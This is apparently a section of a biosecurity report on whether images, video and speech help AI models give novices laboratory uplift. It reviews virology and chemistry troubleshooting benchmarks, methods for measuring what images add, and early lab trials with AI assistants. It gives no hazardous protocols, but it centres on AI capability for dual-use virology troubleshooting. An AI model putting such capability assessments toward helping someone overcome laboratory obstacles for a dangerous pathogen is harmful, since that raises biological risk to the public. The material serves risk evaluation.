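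The more serious objection is that no modality removes the need for practice. The biochemist in the study by Hou and colleagues spoke of having to "train your muscle memory", and the researchers point out that even video can't capture how an object feels in the hand. If this is true, the results would look like those for the difficult manual task in the table, where the photograph still doubles the success rate but adds fewer than 3 percentage points instead of 14. A sceptic who looked at the difference and an enthusiast who looked at the ratio could accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the help was important.

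One reply is that practice works better with quick feedback, which a camera might provide. The primate researcher said that his supervisor sometimes looked at his hardware a week after he built it, when he had forgotten what he did. Some experimental evidence also supports this reply. In *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave beginners mixed-reality goggles in a cleanroom, a dust-controlled facility where people make microscopic devices. The system followed their actions on video and displayed guidance as they worked. In one task, coating a disc with a thin film, beginners with the goggles reached the target thickness on their first attempt. Beginners with only the operating manual either failed to make a continuous film or made one far from the target thickness.

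This gives some support to the view that live guidance can replace some experience, but it is weak evidence about chatbots. The comparison group had neither the internet nor a text-only model, so the result can't show what the video contributed. The guidance also drew on recordings of experts performing the same steps, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Much of it concerned settings and the order of operations, which are easier to correct through guidance than an unsteady hand. Lin and colleagues say the goggles compress months or years of skill acquisition into hours, but doing well while wearing them doesn't show that someone has learned the skill. That distinction matters less for someone who only needs to succeed once.

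Evidence from laboratory biology is so far only suggestive. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues found signs of modest help on tasks involving tacit knowledge, but no statistically significant advantage on its main measure. As I read the argument, bodily skill limits how much a modality can add, and this limit varies greatly between tasks, so the results of a trial on one technique may not apply to another.

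The internet already offers many videos of laboratory techniques, and uplift counts only what a model adds to them. This is a strong objection to the value of generated demonstrations, but a much weaker one to the value of images that the user sends. A recorded video shows someone else doing the task correctly, and a student whose dot is under water may watch it twice without seeing the difference. Posting a photograph on a forum can fill that gap, but the student has to wait and rely on strangers for an answer. A supervisor would be better than either. The largest gains should therefore go to people who have no experienced colleague to ask or would rather not ask one.

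Materials and facilities are a separate obstacle, which images, video and speech cannot remove. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that the necessary laboratories are expensive to set up and run, and hard to acquire without attracting attention. They also quote a critic, Norwood, who argues that repeated real-world testing is unavoidable and that moving from design to physical work is a "significant pinch point".

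Ho and Berg offer two replies that people who worry more could make. Many people already have access to such facilities, legally or not, and the facilities may not always be necessary. Norwood's point about repeated testing also supports both sides, because a user would want to show a camera the last attempt to work out why it failed. Better images and speech would not help someone with no laboratory, but they would help someone who already has one as much as they would help any other beginner. Limited access to facilities therefore reduces the number of people who could benefit more than it reduces the benefit to each of them.

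## How well do models handle laboratory images and video?

To test whether models can interpret laboratory images, such as a photograph of a failed experiment, evaluators have mostly used benchmarks that pair still images with written questions. On the main biology benchmark, two recent models outscored every expert who took it. On a newer benchmark in chemistry and materials science, the best models still do slightly worse than people with PhD-level training. The images may explain little of this difference, because the two benchmarks also differ in answer format and grading.

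### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure whether a model can give the advice a virologist would normally seek from colleagues. Each question describes a laboratory situation, usually with a picture, and asks for the cause of a problem or the best next step.

Sixty-eight virologists wrote the questions, drawing on problems in their own experiments. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and had nearly six years on average. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither the writers nor the reviewers knew each other's identities. SecureBio then discarded any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of more than 500 submissions, 322 questions remained, 221 with an image and 101 with only text.

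The web-search filter makes the test more relevant to uplift than most benchmarks, since a beginner with an ordinary browser probably couldn't have found the answers. SecureBio limited the test to virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods, and left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. Researchers use the remaining techniques every day for legitimate work, so a high score shows that a model is skilled at troubleshooting virology but doesn't show that it would be willing to help an attacker.

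SecureBio gave virologists questions that matched their declared specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model when SecureBio announced the test in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. o3 also outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had been given.

Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published when the VCT launched, adds that GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's biological risk "low" in August 2024, largely on the basis of written tests. The VCT wasn't available then, and outscoring experts on a benchmark doesn't show that a model gives novices uplift. Still, a test of this kind might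 have given OpenAI more reason for concern.

Those scores are now out of date. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the full set, including the images. This was the highest score SecureBio had recorded, about 8 points above o3's a year earlier. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every virologist who had taken the test.

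### What a score of 22% means

The test's strict marking helps explain why specialists averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own field. Each question in its multiple-response format lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this rule in its account of the company's first open-weight model (one that anyone can download).

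If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, their chance of getting full credit on a question with *n* statements is *q*ⁿ. With six statements, a person who is right about 78% of them gets full credit on only about 22.5% of questions (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.225), and a person who is right about 90% of them gets full credit on about 53%. Tossing a coin for each statement would earn full credit less than 2% of the time.

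These figures are only a rough guide, because real judgments aren't independent and the number of statements varies. But they suggest that the virologists knew much more than their 22% score implies. They also suggest that the gap between the virologists and GPT-5.5 would look smaller if each statement were scored separately, though the ranking would probably stay the same.

Experts also disagree with one another. The answer key contains the answers that a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio was surprised by how often individual virologists missed that consensus. It thinks that because the models' training data contain the combined experience of many specialists, the models are good at finding the answer a group of experts would settle on. SecureBio also noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key. As scores rise, it will be harder to tell whether the model or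 the key is wrong in such cases.

AI Frontiers went much further, concluding from the 2025 results that publicly available models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude" because they could give hundreds of millions of people skills previously limited to a few hundred top virologists. This assumes that anyone who asks a model for help gains its skill, which a benchmark without users can't show. SecureBio asked some of its expert participants whether they used language models in their own work. All said no, although almost all expected large productivity gains from a model that could match them on such problems.

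### How much of the score comes from images?

The full VCT score combines image and text questions, so a model could in principle score well mainly by answering the text questions. The latest result, GPT-5.5's 52.0%, is equivalent to about 167 correct answers out of 322. Even if GPT-5.5 had answered all 101 text questions correctly, it would still have needed about 66 of the 221 image questions, or 30%, which is above the virologists' average for the whole test. Its actual image score is almost certainly higher, since no model is likely to have answered every text question correctly.

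The same calculation is less informative for o3, which would have needed to answer only 18% of the image questions correctly. But Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on the VCT's text-only questions and found that o3 did about twice as well as experts. Its score on the full set was also about twice the experts' average, so the image questions seem to have been about as hard for o3, relative to experts, as the text questions.

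None of this proves that the models needed the images, because some questions may be answerable from their wording alone.

Many published VCT results come only from the text questions. Justen, for example, found that the top score on these questions rose more than fourfold across models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Reflection AI used a second version of the test, dated July 2026, and ran only the 107 of its 279 questions that do not require images. Among the 13 open-weight models compared, GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, and Reflection AI's own model, Beam, scored 52%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions.

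It would be easy to put Beam's 52% next to GPT-5.5's 52.0% and conclude that open-weight models had caught up. But the two models answered different questions, and Beam saw no images. Reflection AI itself warns against treating its results as scores on the complete benchmark. The order of the leading models is also uncertain. If the 107 questions were a random sample of similar ones, each score would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is more than the gap between GLM-5.2 and Beam. (The models all answered the same questions, so the uncertainty about the gap may be somewhat smaller.)

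Expert virologists scored 21.1% on the second version's text questions, close to their 22.1% on the first version as a whole. This suggests, though only weakly because the versions differ, that they didn't find questions with images much easier or harder than questions without them.

SecureBio has since opened a public dashboard with scores from all its evaluations. It runs each evaluation with the same settings for every model, which removes some of the differences that make developers' own reports hard to compare. Readers still have to check whether a given VCT score includes the image questions.

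### OpenAI's two troubleshooting sets

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two other sets of laboratory questions that OpenAI has used, both with similar human baselines. One contains 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. OpenAI calls this set "multimodal", and people averaged 40% on it. The other contains 108 written questions about common laboratory protocols. Each question describes a protocol with a serious error and the result of following it, then asks how to fix the procedure. The baseline for this set comes from 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience, who had a median score of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%.

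In August 2025, every model that OpenAI reported on beat the human baseline on the virology set but fell short of both baselines on the protocol set. The answer format is a more likely explanation for this difference than the virology set's use of images. The virology questions are multiple-choice, while the protocol questions require a short written answer.

The protocol questions show how much the answer format can matter. OpenAI adapted them from the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, part of a set of biology research benchmarks called LAB-Bench. AI Frontiers gives an average expert score of 79% on ProtocolQA, presumably in its original form, and 78% for o3. When OpenAI removed the options, the median expert scored 42%. Different experts took part and the questions may not have been exactly the same, but a list of possible answers evidently makes the task much easier, and a person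 with a failed experiment doesn't have one.

Two more of OpenAI's text sets show the same pattern. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert's score of 63%. On TroubleshootingBench, which requires short written answers, every model fell below the 80th-percentile expert's score of 36.4%. To build TroubleshootingBench, experts wrote down protocols they had used themselves that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone carried out a step badly. The questions are all text, but they are closer to hands-on work than most.

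Open-ended questions are not always harder for models than for people. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a specially trained version of gpt-oss beat an approximate expert baseline of 20% on questions with long written answers. Models may struggle less with the open-ended format than with working out for themselves which step of a procedure went wrong.

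#### Comparing the human baselines

The VCT's 22.1% may not be comparable with the 40% on OpenAI's earlier virology set, even though both sets came from SecureBio and Wallace and colleagues describe the VCT as an updated version of the earlier one. OpenAI doesn't say whether people had to choose one answer or every correct answer in the earlier set, or whether they could get partial credit.

The scoring could easily account for the whole difference. The person in the earlier example, who judges 78% of statements correctly, would score about 22% under the VCT's rule but 78% if each statement counted separately. If each question had four options and a single right answer, someone guessing at random would score 25%, more than the virologists' average on the VCT. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it matched the questions to people's specialties. The people who averaged 40% may have been no better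 at virology than those who averaged 22.1%, and possibly worse.

A model that scored 44% would be twice as accurate as the experts in the VCT's baseline but only slightly more accurate than the people in OpenAI's.

The 54% baseline for the protocol questions is also unclear. The model card calls it the experts' consensus score, but Wallace and colleagues, who also worked at OpenAI, call it the 80th percentile. A consensus score is normally the score of the answers experts gave most often, so no individual expert may have reached it. If 54% is the 80th percentile, about one expert in five scored at least that high. The experts' median score of 42% is easier to interpret.

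### A text-only model on a "multimodal" test

OpenAI reported virology results for its gpt-oss models under the heading "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology", although these models accept only text. An appendix to the model card largely explains the mismatch. After outside experts reviewed its methods, OpenAI ran "text-only versions" of the virology set to make the models easier to compare. It also ran the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and Wallace and colleagues say they gave every model only the 101 questions that don't require images, because gpt-oss couldn't process the others.

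OpenAI is less clear about the set of 350 questions. A text-only version could leave out the questions with images, or keep their wording and remove the pictures. In the second case, the models would have answered some questions without images that the question writers thought necessary. Either way, the 40% human baseline probably comes from people who saw the images. If so, the models and the people did not take the same test, and the finding that every model beat the baseline is weaker evidence than it seems that the models outperform people.

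Testing gpt-oss without images was reasonable because it accepts only text. OpenAI acknowledged that this limits the model's use for laboratory work that depends on sight. But OpenAI also used o3 as a reference point for how much gpt-oss might add to the risk, and o3 can interpret images. A text-only comparison leaves out this advantage, so it may understate the gap between the two models for someone who wants help based on a photo of a failed experiment.

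A user could also give gpt-oss another model's description of a photograph. Neither the text-only tests nor the full VCT measures how well this would work.

### Chemistry and materials science

Images in scientific benchmarks often come from publications. LAB-Bench, for example, draws on published papers and protocols, and includes questions about interpreting both figures and protocols. Figures can be difficult, and OpenAI's testers found in 2024 that GPT-4o often made mistakes with complex ones. But a published figure usually has labels, and somebody chose it because it made a point clearly, whereas a beginner's photograph may be badly lit and show a result that nobody intended.

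*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on material from real laboratories, including photographs, instrument screens, microscope images and measurement records. Twenty-two people with laboratory experience turned this material into 756 questions, of which 664 are about organic synthesis (making carbon-based compounds), 92 are about materials science and none are about biology. Each question gives the background to an experiment and asks the model to judge in its own words, for example, what state the experiment is in, what caused a problem or what to do next.

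Li and colleagues marked each answer from 0 to 3 against criteria written for that question, then converted the average to a percentage. The eight models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 45.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41.9%. Because answers could earn partial credit, the top score represents an average of about 1.4 points out of 3, not the share of answers that were right.

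GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also used to mark the answers, without being told which model had written each one. Two experts re-marked about a fifth of Claude's answers, and their average for each category was within 1.4 points of the automatic marks. They didn't re-mark the answers from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so the check can't rule out that those models favoured their own answers, though neither ranked first.

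The models did worst on questions about the work that follows a reaction, such as separating and purifying the product. They averaged 34.9% on these questions, which make up more than half of the set. Li and colleagues point out that such questions often require a model to relate what is visible to what someone did earlier. Results also varied widely between narrower topics. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.3% on questions about experiment notes but only 7.3% on questions about melting points, where no model exceeded 22%.

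Five undergraduates and five participants at PhD level answered 100 of the organic-synthesis questions. The undergraduates averaged 31.0% and the PhD-level group 45.9%. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% and 43.5% on the same questions. With only five people in each group, the small gap between these models and the PhD-level group could easily be due to who took part. Their lead over the undergraduates is much larger, and seven of the eight models beat the undergraduate average. The models seem to have used the images, since their average score fell by about half when Li and colleagues substituted ones that didn't match the questions.

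#### How the models went wrong

Experts also examined the three best models' answers that had not earned full marks. They attributed 40.0% of the errors to the model missing or misinterpreting important evidence, and another 35.8% to explanations or advice that didn't fit the state of the experiment.

One misreading involved thin-layer chromatography, a laboratory technique similar to separating felt-tip ink on wet paper. The picture showed a poor result, which the experts attributed to an unsuitable solvent. The model's answer wrongly attributed it to too much sample, badly applied. Those mistakes can cause poor results, so a beginner would have had little reason to doubt the answer. They might have repeated the experiment with less sample and got the same result.

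In an example of the second kind, a model recommended removing the solid part of a mixture and analysing only the clear liquid. This defeated the purpose of the step, which was to take a representative sample, including the solid. Better visual recognition wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

Models could plausibly make these kinds of error in biology, but the scores don't transfer, because recognising a problem in cultured cells requires different knowledge from recognising one in a chemical mixture.

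### Why the results differ

GPT-5.5 has been tested on both the VCT and LabOPBench, although SecureBio tested a pre-release version. It scored more than twice the experts' average on the VCT but slightly less than the PhD-level participants on LabOPBench. Both tests include images, so the presence of images can't explain the difference.

| Test | Field | Input to the models | Form of answer | Human score | Model score |
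|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, full set | Virology | Text, with images in 221 of 322 questions | Select all correct statements | 22.1% (average) | 52.0% (GPT-5.5, pre-release) |
| VCT, second version, text questions | Virology | Text | Select all correct statements | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| OpenAI's virology set, 2025 | Virology | Text-only versions | Multiple choice | 40% (average) | All above 40% |
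| OpenAI's protocol questions, 2025 | General biology | Text | Short written answer | 42% (median) | All below 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 2025 | General biology | Text | Short written answer | 36.4% (80th percentile) | All below 36.4% |
| LabOPBench, 100 questions | Organic synthesis | Text and images | Written judgment | 45.9% (PhD-level average) | 43.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

In this group of tests, models beat people when the answers were listed but fell short when they had to write their own. This may be because a list gives the model clues about what to look for. If one statement mentions contamination, the model only has to check the image for signs of it. Without the list, it has to notice the contamination and decide that it matters. The written format is closer to a beginner sending a photograph and asking what went wrong, so LabOPBench may be a better guide to that situation than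 the VCT, even though it doesn't cover the relevant science.

Other explanations are possible. Models may know more about virology troubleshooting than about organic synthesis. The VCT's all-or-nothing marking may lower people's scores more than models' scores, because people are more likely to overlook one statement in a long list. The OpenAI results date from August 2025, so newer models might do better on the same written questions.

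The VCT could test fairly directly whether models can help with what a user photographs, since SecureBio says its questions also work in an open-ended form. Virologists and current models could both answer the image questions in their own words, which would change only the answer format. If a model kept its lead over the virologists, that would be much stronger evidence that it can provide this help.

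### From still images to video

None of these tests uses video. Li and colleagues describe theirs as a test of judgment at a single point, which doesn't follow an experiment over time or show the model what happened after its advice. A model monitoring live video has to find the moment that matters itself and respond only then, whereas in a still-image question someone has already chosen that moment.

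Even a low rate of false alarms is a serious problem when checks are frequent and mistakes are rare. Suppose an assistant checks the video every 10 seconds for an hour, or 360 times, and the user makes one mistake. If the assistant has an 80% chance of catching the mistake and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm at each of the other checks, it will average 3.6 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in five will be genuine. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about seven in ten would be genuine. A benchmark that shows the model only moments that require a decision can't distinguish between these two assistants.

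Existing results give little reason to assume that models have solved this. In Chen's comparison, for example, a timer outscored published systems. Lin and colleagues tested mixed-reality goggles that instructed beginners as well as monitoring them, so the beginners' success doesn't show how many mistakes the system would have caught. The work was also not in biology.

An evaluation of a camera-based assistant for biology would need to report how many mistakes it caught, how many false alarms it raised per hour, and how often its warnings came early enough to save the experiment.

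## How can a test separate the effect of a picture or a voice from that of the words?

A model can answer a question correctly without using the picture that comes with it. Suppose a test includes a photograph of the failed chromatography strip in its jar and asks what went wrong, with "the water covered the dot" as one of five options. Beginners often make that mistake, so a model could pick that option without using the photograph. Its score on such questions can therefore reflect both information from the picture and what it could work out from the wording, the options and general knowledge. To separate these, evaluators have to ask the same questions again without the picture, or with a written description in its place.

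### What happens when researchers remove the images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks of images or video. When given only the text, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The benchmark closest to laboratory biology was MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 five-option questions about microscope images. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of these correctly with the images and 43.8% without them.

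The share of accuracy a model keeps without images overstates how much the text alone helps, because random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both scores lowers the share GPT-5.1 kept from 71% to 57%. The effect also varies between models. On the same questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by more than half, from 68.8% to 32.1%. Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but their counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA imply an exception.

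Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two sets of medical questions named after the journals NEJM and JAMA. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right from the text alone, when guessing would give 20%. Its score fell to 20% when they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. If the wording had pointed to the answer, irrelevant options should have made the questions easier. GPT-5 was probably relying on familiar combinations of question and options, some of which it may have memorised from the internet.

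More recent models show the same pattern. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence in biology, chemistry and materials science. They had already removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text. Removing the images lowered every model's accuracy, by 14.5 points on average, but the models kept roughly three-fifths of their original accuracy. Some of the paired runs used slightly different versions of the input, so Han and colleagues treat the result as diagnostic rather than as a strict causal estimate.

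| Questions | Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| NEJM, 175 questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Science Edge Evaluation | Average of 28 models | about 35.5% | about 21% |

How much an image helps depends heavily on the questions. In an exploratory comparison of five models, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that images added 1.2 points on one medical benchmark and 77.3 points on questions about the contents of documents. Careful design can remove most of the shortcuts that let models answer without the image. On the open-ended questions of *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set built from medical scans, models without the scans got only 2–10% right.

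None of these figures can stand in for the same experiment on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose all-or-nothing marking makes lucky guesses rarer.

### Ways of taking the image away

Evaluators can remove an image silently or tell the model that it is missing, and the choice affects the score. GPT-5.1 did worse on MicroVQA when Asadi and colleagues told it there was no image and asked for a best guess than when they removed the image silently. Based on the scores, they suspect that after a silent removal the model behaves as if it had an image and picks up hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess.

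Most models rarely object to a missing image. In tests by Han and colleagues, only 9.2% of the answers given without images noted that visual evidence was missing and withheld a conclusion, although the prompt did ask for an answer. GPT-4o was more cautious in the study by Gu and colleagues. Without the image, it often declined to answer the 175 questions and scored 3.4%, far below chance. GPT-4o scored 43 points higher with the images and GPT-5 only 29 points higher, but much of that difference arose because GPT-4o often declined to guess.

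Refusals are an even bigger problem in biosecurity. Anthropic's Claude models gave no answer to some of Han and colleagues' questions on subjects such as virus–host interactions, and the scoring counted these as errors. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 500 empty refusals and 274 wrong answers that contained text. If a photograph makes a model more or less likely to refuse, a difference in scores will reflect the change in refusals as well as any change in ability. Evaluators should at least report refusals separately.

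Another option is to swap the image for a wrong one, as Li and colleagues did with 100 questions from their chemistry benchmark. The average score of eight models fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 43.5% to 19.5%. A wrong picture can mislead a model, so the drop probably overstates how much the right picture helps compared with no picture. *MedReaMM* (2026), a benchmark of medical diagnosis, supports this with a similar test of words, in which models did worse with captions from other patients' cases than with no captions.

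Gu and colleagues used a more demanding swap on 40 questions, choosing each new image so that a previously wrong option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign that it links pictures to answers only shallowly. The result seems more encouraging than that, because GPT-5 had to change its answer on about half the questions to score 51.7%, and it could hardly have done so without using the images when the wording stayed the same. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret.

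Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. It cut MicroVQA from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's score with images dropped to 15.4%, below chance. The filter removes too many questions to measure what images add. By the published counts, GPT-5.1 got at least 185 more questions right with images than without, but only about 37 of its correct answers remained after filtering. The filter removed the rest of these gains because another model had answered those questions correctly without the image, perhaps by luck. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the filtered scores as absolute measures. Testers can avoid this problem by keeping all the questions and comparing each one with its own image-free version.

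### A paired test with four versions

Simply removing the image is slightly artificial, because a user without a camera would normally describe the problem. A more useful test would give the model each question in four versions that differ only in the evidence supplied: the image, an expert's description of it, a novice's description, or none of these. *Lost in Perception* (2026) does something similar with physics and geometry diagrams, comparing the diagram with no diagram, a caption written by the model and a caption written by a person. For laboratory help, the novice's description is the most important addition because it is the closest to what a beginner would type without an image.

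Suppose a model answers 200 questions in each version, with these invented results:

| Evidence given with the question | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 110 | 55% |
| Expert's description | 120 | 60% |
| Novice's description | 80 | 40% |
| Neither | 70 | 35% |

The model scores 20 points higher with the image than with neither image nor description, but only 15 points higher than with a novice's description, which itself adds 5 points. The 15-point difference is the better estimate of what a camera would add for a beginner. The model also scores 5 points higher with the expert's description than with the image, because it reads the image imperfectly. Better image reading might therefore raise the camera's advantage over the novice's words to about 20 points.

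#### Is the difference more than chance?

Because all four versions use the same questions, evaluators can compare the answers one question at a time. For the image and the novice's description, suppose the results are:

| | Right with novice's description | Wrong with novice's description |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with image** | 65 | 45 |
| **Wrong with image** | 15 | 75 |

On 140 questions, the model was right both times or wrong both times, so these can't show which version is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 60. If the image and the description were equally useful, those 60 should split about evenly, with 30 on each side. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

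(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15

When there is no real difference, this statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time and reaches 15 about once in 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point advantage runs from about 8 to 22 points.

The 5-point gap between the image and the expert's description is harder to establish. If the model got 30 questions right only with the expert's description and 20 only with the image, the statistic would be (30 − 20)² / 50 = 2, which chance could easily produce. A test with 200 questions may therefore be large enough to show that photographs help, but too small to show that the model reads them worse than an expert does. Models can also give different answers to the same question on different days. Asking each question several times reduces this noise, but evaluators should average the repeats for each question rather than count them as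 extra questions.

### Writing fair descriptions

An expert can easily give away the answer while describing a picture. In *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), expert-written summaries of scans raised the accuracy of four models by 41.5 to 50.5 points. The experts wrote the summaries with diagnosis in mind, so some of the gain may have come from their judgment about which findings mattered. An expert describing the chromatography strip should say where the water line is but not that the ink has washed into the jar. Having experts write their descriptions before they see the question helps prevent this problem.

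Many novices should write the other descriptions, so that the result doesn't depend on how observant one person is. Having them work from the photograph isolates the effect of the picture. Letting them see the real jar is more realistic, but they can then mention things the photograph doesn't show, such as how long the strip stood in the water, which changes what information the model receives. Evaluators could add a version in which the model asks the novice one follow-up question, and another that combines the photograph with the novice's words, as a real user probably would.

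The gap between results with the image and with the expert's description may also have causes other than misread details. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) gave models the same problem as text, as an image of the text, and as text the model had copied from the image. Models could usually copy the text accurately and solve the problem from their copy, yet did worse when they worked directly from the image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models wrote much shorter answers to questions presented as images, which may be one reason. One model's average response shrank from 618 characters to 32. Calculation errors became 1.5 times as common, while errors of factual knowledge hardly changed.

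These results come from pictures of text and may not carry over to laboratory photographs. Still, they are a reason to add a version in which the model first describes the photograph and then answers from its description. If that closed the gap, the model could see the important details but wasn't reasoning well from them.

A paired test still measures only the model's answers, so it can't replace trials with people.

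### Turning written questions into speech

Speech is easier to compare with text, because the same words can be typed or spoken. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice abilities by converting existing written questions to audio with Voice Engine, its speech generator, and playing the audio to the model. OpenAI then scored a transcript of the spoken reply, except in tests where the sound itself mattered, such as whether the model was imitating someone's voice.

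This method showed that GPT-4o's refusals were similar in text and speech:

| Measure | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that were not unsafe | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Responses that did not refuse unnecessarily | 0.81 | 0.82 |

These were general safety tests, not biological ones. The first row could look less reassuring if described as a two-fifths increase in the share of unsafe responses, from 5% to 7%. The two averages alone don't show whether chance could explain that increase. Because each spoken question had a written version, McNemar's test would suit this comparison too, using the requests to which GPT-4o responded safely in only one form.

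A model that refuses equally often in both forms may still give less accurate help in one of them. OpenAI raised this issue for medicine when it ran 22 written evaluations of GPT-4o's clinical knowledge and said that further work was needed to find out whether the results would carry over to audio. The closest it came to testing spoken biology was a set of academic questions that included college biology and virology, but it used these to compare different voices, not speech with text. GPT-4o did slightly but not significantly worse with 27 voices of English speakers from many countries than with OpenAI's own standard voices. This eased one worry about the method, that synthetic speech might not represent users' accents.

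OpenAI named several other limits. Equations, code and text that relies on symbols or layout are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI left out or rewrote such questions. When GPT-4o made a mistake, the fault could lie with the speech generator. Clean synthetic recordings lack the background noise, cross-talk (other people speaking at the same time) and variations in tone of ordinary speech. OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that GPT-4o's safeguards were less reliable when the audio was poor.

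In spoken requests for laboratory help, the wording may matter more than the sound. An exam question read aloud is fluent and complete, whereas someone holding a pipette might say, "It's gone a funny colour, is that right?" Evaluators could record novices asking for help in their own words, then test the model separately on the recordings and on accurate transcripts. Any difference between the two sets of answers would come from the sound. Comparing the transcripts with questions typed by similar novices would show whether people ask for different things when they speak.

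### Could written questions become images or video?

Converting a written question into an image is harder than converting it into speech, which preserves the words. The simplest method is to render the text as an image, but that mainly tests whether the model can read. A more realistic method is to generate a picture of the situation. If the written question includes a sentence saying that the water covers the dot, the evaluator has to remove that sentence and show this in the picture instead, or the picture will be redundant.

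A generated picture would probably show the details in the written question clearly, without the glare and clutter of a beginner's photograph. The image generator could also make mistakes. If it drew the water just below the dot, the picture would no longer match the answer key, and the model being tested would lose a point for describing the picture correctly. Experts would have to check every image, so converting questions to pictures would save much less effort than converting them to speech.

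Turning a written question into a video would require inventing even more detail. The question might say that a student lowered the strip into too much water, but whoever makes the video also has to decide how quickly the student lowers it, what the student does before and after, and whether a hand blocks the view.

It therefore seems better to start with real photographs and recordings of harmless work and write the descriptions afterwards. With video, evaluators could give the model the full recording, a single frame chosen by an expert, a frame chosen by a novice, or a novice's description. If the model did as well with the expert's frame as with the full recording, movement would have added little. If it also did much worse with the novice's frame, the main benefit of video would be that the user doesn't have to know which moment to show.

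## What happened when people used AI models in a real laboratory?

Two published studies have compared novices doing laboratory work with an AI model to novices who had only the internet. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had ten participants, and a trial by the non-profit Active Site had 153. In both, people with models did better at some parts of the work, but neither study showed convincingly that more of them finished it. Neither can show what images, video or speech contributed, although the Los Alamos team did try a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features.

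### A camera and a voice at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues first gave volunteers a multimodal ChatGPT that could take in and produce video, speech and text. Volunteers generally found the interface distracting and ended up relying on the text, although the researchers had expected untrained people to follow spoken and visual instructions more easily than written ones. Some said the model interrupted them with questions too often, some disliked its voice, and some had trouble setting up the camera to show their workspace. ChatGPT also kept telling people at this stage to press a red button that didn't exist.

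This is weak evidence against cameras and speech. The researchers published no figures for this stage, not even the number of volunteers. They note that the interface was less refined than the ones AI companies offer the public, and they gave volunteers only general instructions on using it. Better software could fix an irritating voice or too many questions. The red button is more worrying, but the researchers don't report whether the machine was in view when the model described it, so the model either misread the picture or guessed without seeing the machine, as a text-only model might.

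For the experiment they reported in full, Romero-Severson and colleagues switched to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and volunteers typed their questions at a terminal. This seemed to solve both problems, though the volunteers now complained that the answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work. Because the model and the modalities changed together, either could have caused the improvement. The researchers still think that vision, video and voice will probably be essential to the kind of lab assistant most useful to low-skilled people.

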